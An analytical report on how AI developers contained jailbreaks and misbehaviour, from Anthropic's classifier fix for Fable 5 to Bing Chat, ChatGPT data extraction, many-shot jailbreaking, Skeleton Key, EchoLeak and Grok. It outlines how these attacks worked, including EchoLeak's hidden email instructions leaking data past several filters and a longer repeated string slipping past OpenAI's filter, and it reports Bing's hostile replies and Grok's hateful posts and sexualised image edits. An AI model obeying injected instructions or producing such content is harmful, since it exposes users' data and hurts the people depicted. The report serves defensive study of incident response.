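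Anthropic worked closely with the government to train a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Because an attacker can keep retrying, it matters what the model reveals in the remaining cases. Anthropic says that the model may then give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

Anthropic didn't report the number of attempts or how well the classifier stopped variants. The Rapid Response experiment showed that a fix can work much better on familiar attacks than on altered ones, so the 99% figure doesn't measure protection against the next version of the technique.

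When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 tells the user and hands the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's own tests showed that Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration, so the fallback doesn't necessarily prevent the output that started the dispute. It does keep blocked requests from reaching a model with Mythos-level ability, which would be valuable if a later variant worked on harder targets.

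Even before the new classifier, Anthropic had given Fable 5 a much wider safety margin than any earlier model. In July, Anthropic published the categories that Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers should distinguish.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, hiding an attack from security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't | Block until Anthropic can better identify trusted users |
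| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing simple or already identified flaws, managing patches | Allow, apart from false positives |

Much of the work in Amazon's report seems to belong in the last two rows. Anthropic trained a classifier to block that work, and in doing so gave up some of the harmless work it wanted Fable 5 to do. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gave no figure for the increase.

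Moussouris had warned that a fix would weaken the model for defence, and the false positives support this. Her earlier claim that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour was too strong if fixing it only meant blocking the reported technique. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she pointed out that routine coding and debugging are the daily work of defence, and that most organisations will never qualify for access to Mythos. Attackers could meanwhile use foreign or open-weight models. Luta Security sells help with managing vulnerabilities, so she has a professional interest in the subject, but Anthropic's own description of the side effects matches hers.

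### What Anthropic promised

Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his explanation, which cited a BIS evaluation of the risks the models "now presented". According to DW, his letter said that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively. The company's own list of commitments was longer:

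- A new team will monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.
- It will notify the government of significant jailbreaks, share the fixes for testing, and start containing the most severe ones once it has confirmed them.
- Government testers will get earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards and help from Anthropic's staff.
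- Government agencies will see Anthropic's reports on misuse before publication, and the company will join a federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.
- Anthropic will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work with other developers and the government on a voluntary security standard, and with its partners on the severity scale.

Round-the-clock monitoring shortens the wait before someone reads a report. It wouldn't necessarily have prevented the June dispute, because Amazon had already reached Anthropic and the disagreement was over what to do next. The promises to notify the government and agree on severity address that problem more directly. However, Anthropic set no deadlines in hours for confirming a report or notifying officials, so outsiders would find it hard to judge whether it had acted too slowly.

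The testing commitments also apply mainly to the US government. AISI tested Mythos 5 before release but not its successor, Mythos 5.1, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. More American testing could partly make up for this, but AISI's experts had already learned how to get past the previous model's safeguards.

### Loosening the safeguards

Anthropic began to relax some restrictions within weeks. In July it released Opus 5 with the same cybersecurity safeguards as Fable 5, except that, according to Anthropic, they permitted more work on vulnerabilities in source code. This carried less risk because Opus 5 is substantially worse than Mythos 5 at exploiting vulnerabilities.

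The biology safeguards, which were unrelated to Amazon's report, show how Anthropic narrows a wide safety margin. The near-total block at launch had let Anthropic avoid delaying the whole model by weeks or months. On 7 August, Anthropic released a retrained classifier that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests.

Most of the improvement was in clinical work and everyday questions, such as how to interpret a lab result. Fable 5 still handed over requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, which by then went to Opus 5, so it remained unsuitable for professional drug development. Loosening the restrictions further is difficult because medicine and weapons overlap. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

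Reducing false positives in cybersecurity took longer. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports a 60% reduction in false positives with the changes in Fable 5.1. The model's system card also says that its cybersecurity safeguards cause fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, before the June classifier. This suggests that Anthropic had more than reversed the increase in false positives from its emergency fix, although doing so took until September and a new model.

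The number of programmers whose harmless requests go to a weaker model may have fallen by less than 60%, because Anthropic also widened Fable 5.1's safety margin. In the system card, Anthropic defines false positives as uses that the classifier isn't intended to block, so the 60% figure may exclude harmless requests that the classifier blocks deliberately as part of that margin.

The Trajectory Labs tests of Fable 5.1 suggest that Anthropic's policy also moved closer to Moussouris's view. Nearly all the possible breaks in those tests came from permitted requests similar to those the Amazon researchers made in June. This time Anthropic explained why it allowed the requests instead of blocking each one as a jailbreak.

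### What one case can teach

Anthropic and the government agreed on a targeted classifier, tested it and returned the model to service within 19 days of the order, which gives a rough upper limit for this kind of repair. The technical work may have taken much less time, since the two sides were also negotiating over access and future cooperation. Anthropic's account omits the dates when Amazon's report arrived and when the classifier was ready. Other developers could use those dates to separate the time needed for the fix from the time spent negotiating.

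The case can't show whether the shutdown prevented an attack. Neither side has published evidence that criminals were using the technique, and no comparable model with the same weakness stayed online. The case also can't show whether the classifier, the commitments or improved relations persuaded the government to lift the controls. Few jailbreak reports come from a major investor whose chief executive can call the Treasury secretary, so most developers won't face the same sequence of events.

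The case suggests a way to handle a credible report while its severity is in dispute. The developer could send a limited group of requests to a weaker model for, say, 48 hours and test the technique on harder tasks in the meantime. The developer would lift the restriction if the technique added no dangerous ability, and would already have reduced the exposure if it did. Doing this for every screenshot posted online would cause too many false positives to be worthwhile, but Amazon's researchers had documented a method that Anthropic could try to reproduce.

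## Case reports: other incidents from 2023 to 2026

The US government forced the withdrawal of Fable 5, but in most public incidents the company chose its own first measure, ranging from limiting the length of conversations to warning competitors in private. The table lists seven incidents at Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Not all began with an exploit. Bing Chat could turn hostile when a conversation went on too long, and a faulty update by xAI preceded Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025. The companies still had to contain the behaviour before they fully understood it.

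| Incident | How it surfaced | First known measure |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat's hostile replies | Users and journalists shared conversations, February 2023 | Microsoft capped the length of conversations, 17 February 2023 |
| ChatGPT revealing its training data | Researchers told OpenAI, 30 August 2023 | OpenAI filtered repetitive requests, around 28 November 2023 |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | Anthropic's own research | Anthropic briefed other developers, before 2 April 2024 |
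| Skeleton Key | Microsoft's own tests, April to May 2024 | Microsoft told the affected developers and filtered requests on its cloud, by June 2024 |
| EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot | A security firm told Microsoft, January 2025 | Microsoft tried a fix on its servers, April 2025 |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | Users and staff noticed them, 8 July 2025 | xAI switched off Grok's replies on X the same day |
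| Grok's sexualised images of real people | Users and the press complained, from late December 2025 | X threatened to suspend users, 3 January 2026 |

### Shorter conversations for Bing Chat

Microsoft announced the chatbot in its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023 and admitted users from a waiting list. Within days, users and journalists were sharing conversations in which it sounded angry or confused. In one, the bot wrote that it felt "betrayed and angry" after learning that the user was a journalist (Prakash, 2023).

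Microsoft explained in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post on the first week, that conversations of 15 or more questions could confuse the model and that users could provoke it into replying in the wrong tone. On 17 February, ten days after the unveiling according to TechHQ's *ChatGPT*, Microsoft limited users to five exchanges per conversation and 50 per day. When a conversation reached its limit, the system cleared it so that the model started afresh.

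This was a blunt measure, but Microsoft could apply it without knowing why long conversations went wrong, and it covered every variant that depended on length. The limit was a third of the length at which the company had seen trouble. Microsoft defended it by saying most users found their answers within five exchanges and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The 1% figure supports the daily limit much better than the limit per conversation. Judging how stopping at five exchanges affected users would require knowing how many harmless conversations used to run to between six and fourteen.

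Many users disliked the change. Fortune (2023) reported that Bing also began to decline questions it had answered a week earlier, such as technical ones about how it worked. A limit on length doesn't explain this, so Microsoft had presumably tightened something else.

Microsoft raised Bing Chat's limits in steps. Endicott reported in *Bing Chat*, for Windows Central, that they rose to six exchanges per conversation and 60 per day within about a week. Okemwa (2023) reported in *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* that they had reached 30 and 300 by 1 June. Raising a limit gradually lets staff see whether the problem returns before they raise it again.

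The lasting fix is less clear. In April, Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) still described the limit as the solution and said the company was evaluating others. Conversations of 30 exchanges were twice as long as those that had caused trouble in February. Microsoft may have improved the model by then or decided to accept more risk.

### A narrow filter for ChatGPT

On 11 July 2023, a researcher working on another project noticed that ChatGPT behaved strangely when a prompt involved repeating a word. *Extracting training data from ChatGPT*, the research team's own account, reports that such prompts could make the model stop repeating and print passages memorised in training, including a real email address and phone number. It puts the cost of obtaining several megabytes of this text at about $200.

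The researchers took until 31 July to realise what they had found, because memorised text and invented text can look the same. They told the two apart by searching about ten terabytes of internet data for long exact matches. In their strongest test, more than 5% of the output consisted of word-for-word copies at least 50 tokens long. They sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August and published on 28 November, after the usual 90-day disclosure period.

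They also warned that a filter for repeated words would be easy to build but would not fix the underlying problem, which was that the model had memorised its training data and could fall out of its normal behaviour. In *Bye Bye Bye*, Breitenbach and Wood (2024), who worked at Dropbox, a file-storage company that used OpenAI's models in its products, found that OpenAI's filter looked for repetitions of a single token. In early January 2024, they got around it with a slightly longer repeated string and extracted training data from GPT-4 as well as GPT-3.5.

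Dropbox reported the new variant to OpenAI on 24 January. OpenAI asked for 90 days, but by 29 January Dropbox saw that a wider filter was blocking the variant. OpenAI had taken roughly three months from the first report to deploy the original filter. That figure is approximate because Breitenbach and Wood say in one place that the filter was running by the time the original paper came out and in another that it followed the paper. The second repair was probably faster because OpenAI only had to extend an existing filter.

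OpenAI might have avoided the second round. Dropbox had published evidence in the summer of 2023 that repeated sequences of characters could make these models ignore their instructions. Comparing the new report with that one would have given staff a good reason to test longer strings before releasing the first filter.

The repair also seems to have missed some copies of the model. The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data* describes a reporter's test of the original technique on GPT-3.5 through Microsoft's cloud after OpenAI's repair. The model still broke down into random text, although the reporter couldn't confirm that any of it came from the training data.

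As a side effect, ChatGPT began to flag requests to repeat a word "forever" as violations of its terms of service, according to 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words 'Forever'*. Few people need an endless list of one word, so this hardly affected ordinary users. Dropbox had also reported that such requests could occupy OpenAI's servers for perhaps half an hour. OpenAI added a time limit without confirming that this was a bug.

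A 2026 report to OpenAI suggests that it is still hard to tell whether a model has leaked private data or made it up. Uzonyi (2026), in *URGENT*, reported that ChatGPT had exposed other users' personal and health information. Bugcrowd, the platform that received the report, lists it as top priority, accepted and fixed, with a reward of $2,000. By Uzonyi's account, OpenAI's side reopened the report before validating it, and he calls the episode a triage failure. The public entry doesn't give enough dates to work out how long the repair took. Leaks of this kind are hard for outsiders to confirm because only the company can check whether private details belong to another customer, whereas anyone can check memorised web pages against the web.

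### Warning competitors about shared weaknesses

Anthropic's own researchers found many-shot jailbreaking, so no outside reporter was setting a deadline. The attack fills a long prompt with invented examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) describes tests with up to 256 examples. At the start of 2023, models could typically read about 4,000 tokens at once, too few for such a prompt. A year later some could read a million, an improvement that customers wanted but that also made the attack practical.

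Anthropic privately gave details of the attack to academics and competing developers before publishing it on 2 April 2024. It argued that publication was reasonable because the attack was simple enough for others to find soon, and because the models of the time couldn't yet do catastrophic harm. It didn't say when it had discovered the technique or how much notice its competitors got, so outsiders can't judge whether those competitors had time to respond.

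The most complete fix would have been to limit prompt length. Microsoft had done something similar with Bing, but Anthropic didn't want to take long inputs away from its customers. Retraining the model to refuse the attack prompts only delayed the attack, because an attacker could add more examples until it worked again. Classifying and modifying prompts before the model read them worked better, cutting the attack success rate from 61% to 2% in one test.

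That is a more useful public statement than most companies make about a fix, although it covers only one case and omits the effect on harmless prompts. Anthropic said it was still studying that effect and watching for variations that might evade detection.

Two months later, Microsoft published a jailbreak called Skeleton Key. Its *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique* reports that the jailbreak worked on seven models from six companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, in tests from April and May 2024. After the jailbreak, users could ask for forbidden content directly, and the model would supply it with a warning attached. Security Boulevard's *Skeleton Key the Latest Jailbreak Threat to AI Models* (2024) dates Microsoft's notice to June, so Microsoft took at most about three months from its first tests to a public fix.

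Microsoft hosted other companies' models on its Azure cloud and built its Copilot assistants on similar technology, but it hadn't trained any of the seven models. It told the affected developers, updated Copilot, and used an input filter called Prompt Shields to block the attack on models it managed in Azure. A hosting company can thus contain an exploit for its own customers before the developer retrains the model. This is especially useful for open-weight models such as Meta's Llama 3.

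Microsoft advised customers to choose the filter's most restrictive setting but didn't say how many harmless requests that would block or how often the jailbreak succeeded after the fix. The jailbreak had failed against GPT-4 in an ordinary user message and worked only when the tester put it in the system prompt. This suggests that a more lasting fix would be for the developer to train the model to give the system prompt more authority than the user.

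Researchers later used both attacks in the Rapid Response benchmark, and Skeleton Key still worked on small, undefended models in Chen and colleagues' 2025 tests. That doesn't mean Anthropic's or Microsoft's own fixes had failed.

### Five months to repair Copilot

EchoLeak was a prompt injection against Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and files. An attacker only had to send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. If Copilot later read that email while preparing an answer, the instructions could make it send confidential data to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

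Aim Security, a startup that sells protection for AI systems, found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Microsoft tried a fix in April and found further problems in May, and that Aim waited until the repair was complete before publishing on 11 June. Aim's co-founder said that five months was very long for a flaw of this kind, and that Microsoft had needed time to find the right teams and explain the problem to them.

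Novelty is only part of the explanation. Willison's *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* describes EchoLeak as an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Copilot was one of those products. *Trust No AI* (2024) records an earlier Copilot leak through a hostile email, which required the user to click a link. Its finder discovered and reported it in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it in July, also about five months later. Microsoft therefore had good reason to have a team ready for another such leak.

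A better explanation is that the attack combined several weaknesses. Ravia (2025) says in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that Aim found more than one route, and that the main one got past a classifier, a link filter, a browser restriction and Copilot's citation of its sources. Fixing any one of these could stop the demonstrated attack but leave another route open, which may be what happened in April.

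According to Ravia, a company's administrators had no setting that would have prevented the attack in the meantime. Microsoft could perhaps have stopped Copilot from reading emails from outside the company until the repair was ready, but many customers use that feature daily. There is no public account of whether Microsoft considered this. Microsoft and Aim both said they knew of no affected customers, which made waiting easier to defend.

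EchoLeak got a CVE number because it resembled an ordinary software flaw. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, shows that Microsoft reserved the number on 9 April and published it on 11 June. Microsoft rated its own flaw more severely than the US National Vulnerability Database did, at 9.3 out of 10 compared with 7.5, because it counted effects beyond Copilot and some ability to alter information.

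SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft had patched EchoLeak on its own servers and that customers didn't need to act. The database still treats it much like a flaw in software that people install. In November 2026, the database's automated forecast estimated a 7.2% chance that attackers would use EchoLeak within 30 days, higher than for about 94% of catalogued flaws. That estimate is hard to take seriously because Microsoft had repaired the hosted service seventeen months earlier.

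### Grok's instructions and Grok's images

xAI's chatbot Grok replies publicly to posts on X, Elon Musk's social network. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, an update accidentally restored a set of old instructions. They told Grok to match the tone of the post it was answering and not to worry about offending people. In threads that contained extremist posts, Grok added antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler.

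*Groks instructies*, an unofficial copy of xAI's statement, says staff noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July and switched Grok off on X at about 3.13 p.m., 16 hours after the update. Other products that used xAI's models stayed online. Staff then tested parts of Grok's instructions separately to find the lines responsible, and deleted the whole restored set of instructions. Before finishing, they replayed the posts and threads that had triggered the replies. The company also promised better monitoring and more checks before release.

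Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported that xAI apologised late that Friday and that Grok had resumed posting. Some users mocked the fix and called for the old behaviour to return. The main side effect was that Grok stopped replying on X while staff worked on the fix.

The faulty update probably wasn't the whole cause. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, notes that xAI had changed Grok's published instructions over the preceding holiday weekend to encourage politically incorrect claims. Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) describes an antisemitic reply from 5 July, two days before the update, and quotes a critic who said Grok had used one antisemitic phrase hundreds of times. If so, deleting the restored instructions removed the worst trigger but not the underlying tendency.

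It was also xAI's third public failure of this kind in six months. In February, an employee had told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Users spotted the line because xAI published Grok's instructions, and the company removed it immediately, according to Fortune (2025). In May, Grok raised "white genocide" in unrelated conversations, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change. A system prompt is quick to repair but just as quick to break through carelessness, so even small edits need testing.

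In late December 2025, users asked Grok to edit photographs of real people, including children, so that they appeared undressed or in sexual poses. The ordinary image tool made these edits without an elaborate jailbreak. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) reported that X took nearly a week to respond officially. On 3 January, X warned that people who made illegal images could lose their accounts and face legal consequences, but it announced no change to Grok.

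Suspending accounts is a poor first measure when an ordinary feature causes the harm. By the time X suspends someone, the image exists and may have spread, and anyone else can still make another. X could have acted faster, since it had switched Grok off within a day in July.

The restrictions came in stages. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) mentions a first limit on creating and editing images in the second week of January. On 14 January, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. DW reported that this applied to paying subscribers too, and that X would block users from generating such images in places where they were illegal. TechSpot (2026) reported that only subscribers could now create or edit any images through Grok's account. A paywall reduces the number of users and makes them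 easier to identify, but it doesn't restrict what subscribers can generate.

By then, California's attorney general had opened an investigation, and several countries had blocked Grok or begun inquiries, according to The Star's *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026). Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reported that the British regulator Ofcom was investigating X under a law that allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. Three US senators had asked Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*.

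The new block didn't work reliably at first. A day after the announcement, The Washington Times (2026) cited several reports that users could still undress people in images, and TechSpot cited reports that the restriction was easy to bypass. In October, Ofcom (2026) published an update on its Grok investigation, nine months after opening it.

### Comparing the response times

The first measure took from 16 hours to about three months. The times below are not strictly comparable, because some start from a private report and others from a launch or a public complaint.

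| Incident | Time to first measure | Time to wider or lasting fix | Main side effect | Did the problem return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 10 days from launch | Unclear; limits eased over three and a half months | Harmless long conversations cut short | Unclear |
| ChatGPT training data | About 3 months from the report | 5 months from the first report, 5 days from the second | Warnings for some repetitive requests | Yes, as a variant within six weeks |
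| Many-shot jailbreaking | Not published | Not published | Not published | Researchers still used it as a test in late 2024 |
| Skeleton Key | At most about 3 months from the first tests | The same | Not published | Still worked on unprotected models in 2025 |
| EchoLeak | About 3 months from the report | About 5 months | None reported | The first fix was incomplete |
| Grok, July 2025 | 16 hours from the faulty update | Within 4 days | Grok's replies on X went offline | A different failure followed in January |
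| Grok, January 2026 | About a week to a warning, up to two weeks to a restriction | Two and a half weeks to a wider block | Fewer image tools, even for harmless edits | Yes, reports of bypasses within a day |

Companies acted fastest when they could limit or switch off a feature without first finding the cause. Microsoft's cap on Bing and xAI's shutdown in July were both examples. Both measures affected all users, including those who had done nothing wrong, but the companies could reverse them gradually or within days.

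Three of the first measures were too narrow, and each company had to act again. OpenAI filtered the kind of repetition in the researchers' example, Microsoft's April repair left other problems in Copilot, and X at first threatened users without changing the tool. A narrow fix avoids disrupting harmless users, so it can still be the right choice for a minor exploit if staff test obvious variants before closing the case. Dropbox found the gap in OpenAI's filter during a routine review of its own products, which suggests that OpenAI could have found it too.

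Public pressure alone doesn't explain how fast a company responds. It may have hurried Microsoft in 2023 and xAI in July 2025, but X faced at least as much pressure in January 2026 and took far longer to restrict Grok. X began by blaming its users, whereas xAI had accepted in July that its own system was at fault. Companies sometimes respond quickly to private reports too. OpenAI widened its filter within five days of hearing from Dropbox.

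### Which incidents become public

The public record includes few incidents that companies contained quietly. Most well-known incidents became public because the harm happened in public, an outside researcher wanted to publish, or the company had a research result to announce. Staff who spot a new jailbreak in the logs and block it within hours have little reason to write about it, and a detailed account might help the next attacker.

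Public reports could greatly overstate how often companies fail. Suppose a company handles 90 exploits quickly and 10 badly. If 2% of the quick responses and 60% of the bad ones become public, outsiders will hear of about two successes and six failures. They would conclude that the company fails about 75% of the time, although its actual failure rate is 10%.

Public cases are also biased in the other direction, because a flaw that a company hasn't fixed may stay secret for as long as its finder agrees to wait. Anthropic put some mitigations in place before publishing many-shot jailbreaking, and Aim held back EchoLeak until Microsoft had fixed it. Public cases can therefore show how a response goes wrong, but we can't use them to estimate how often that happens.
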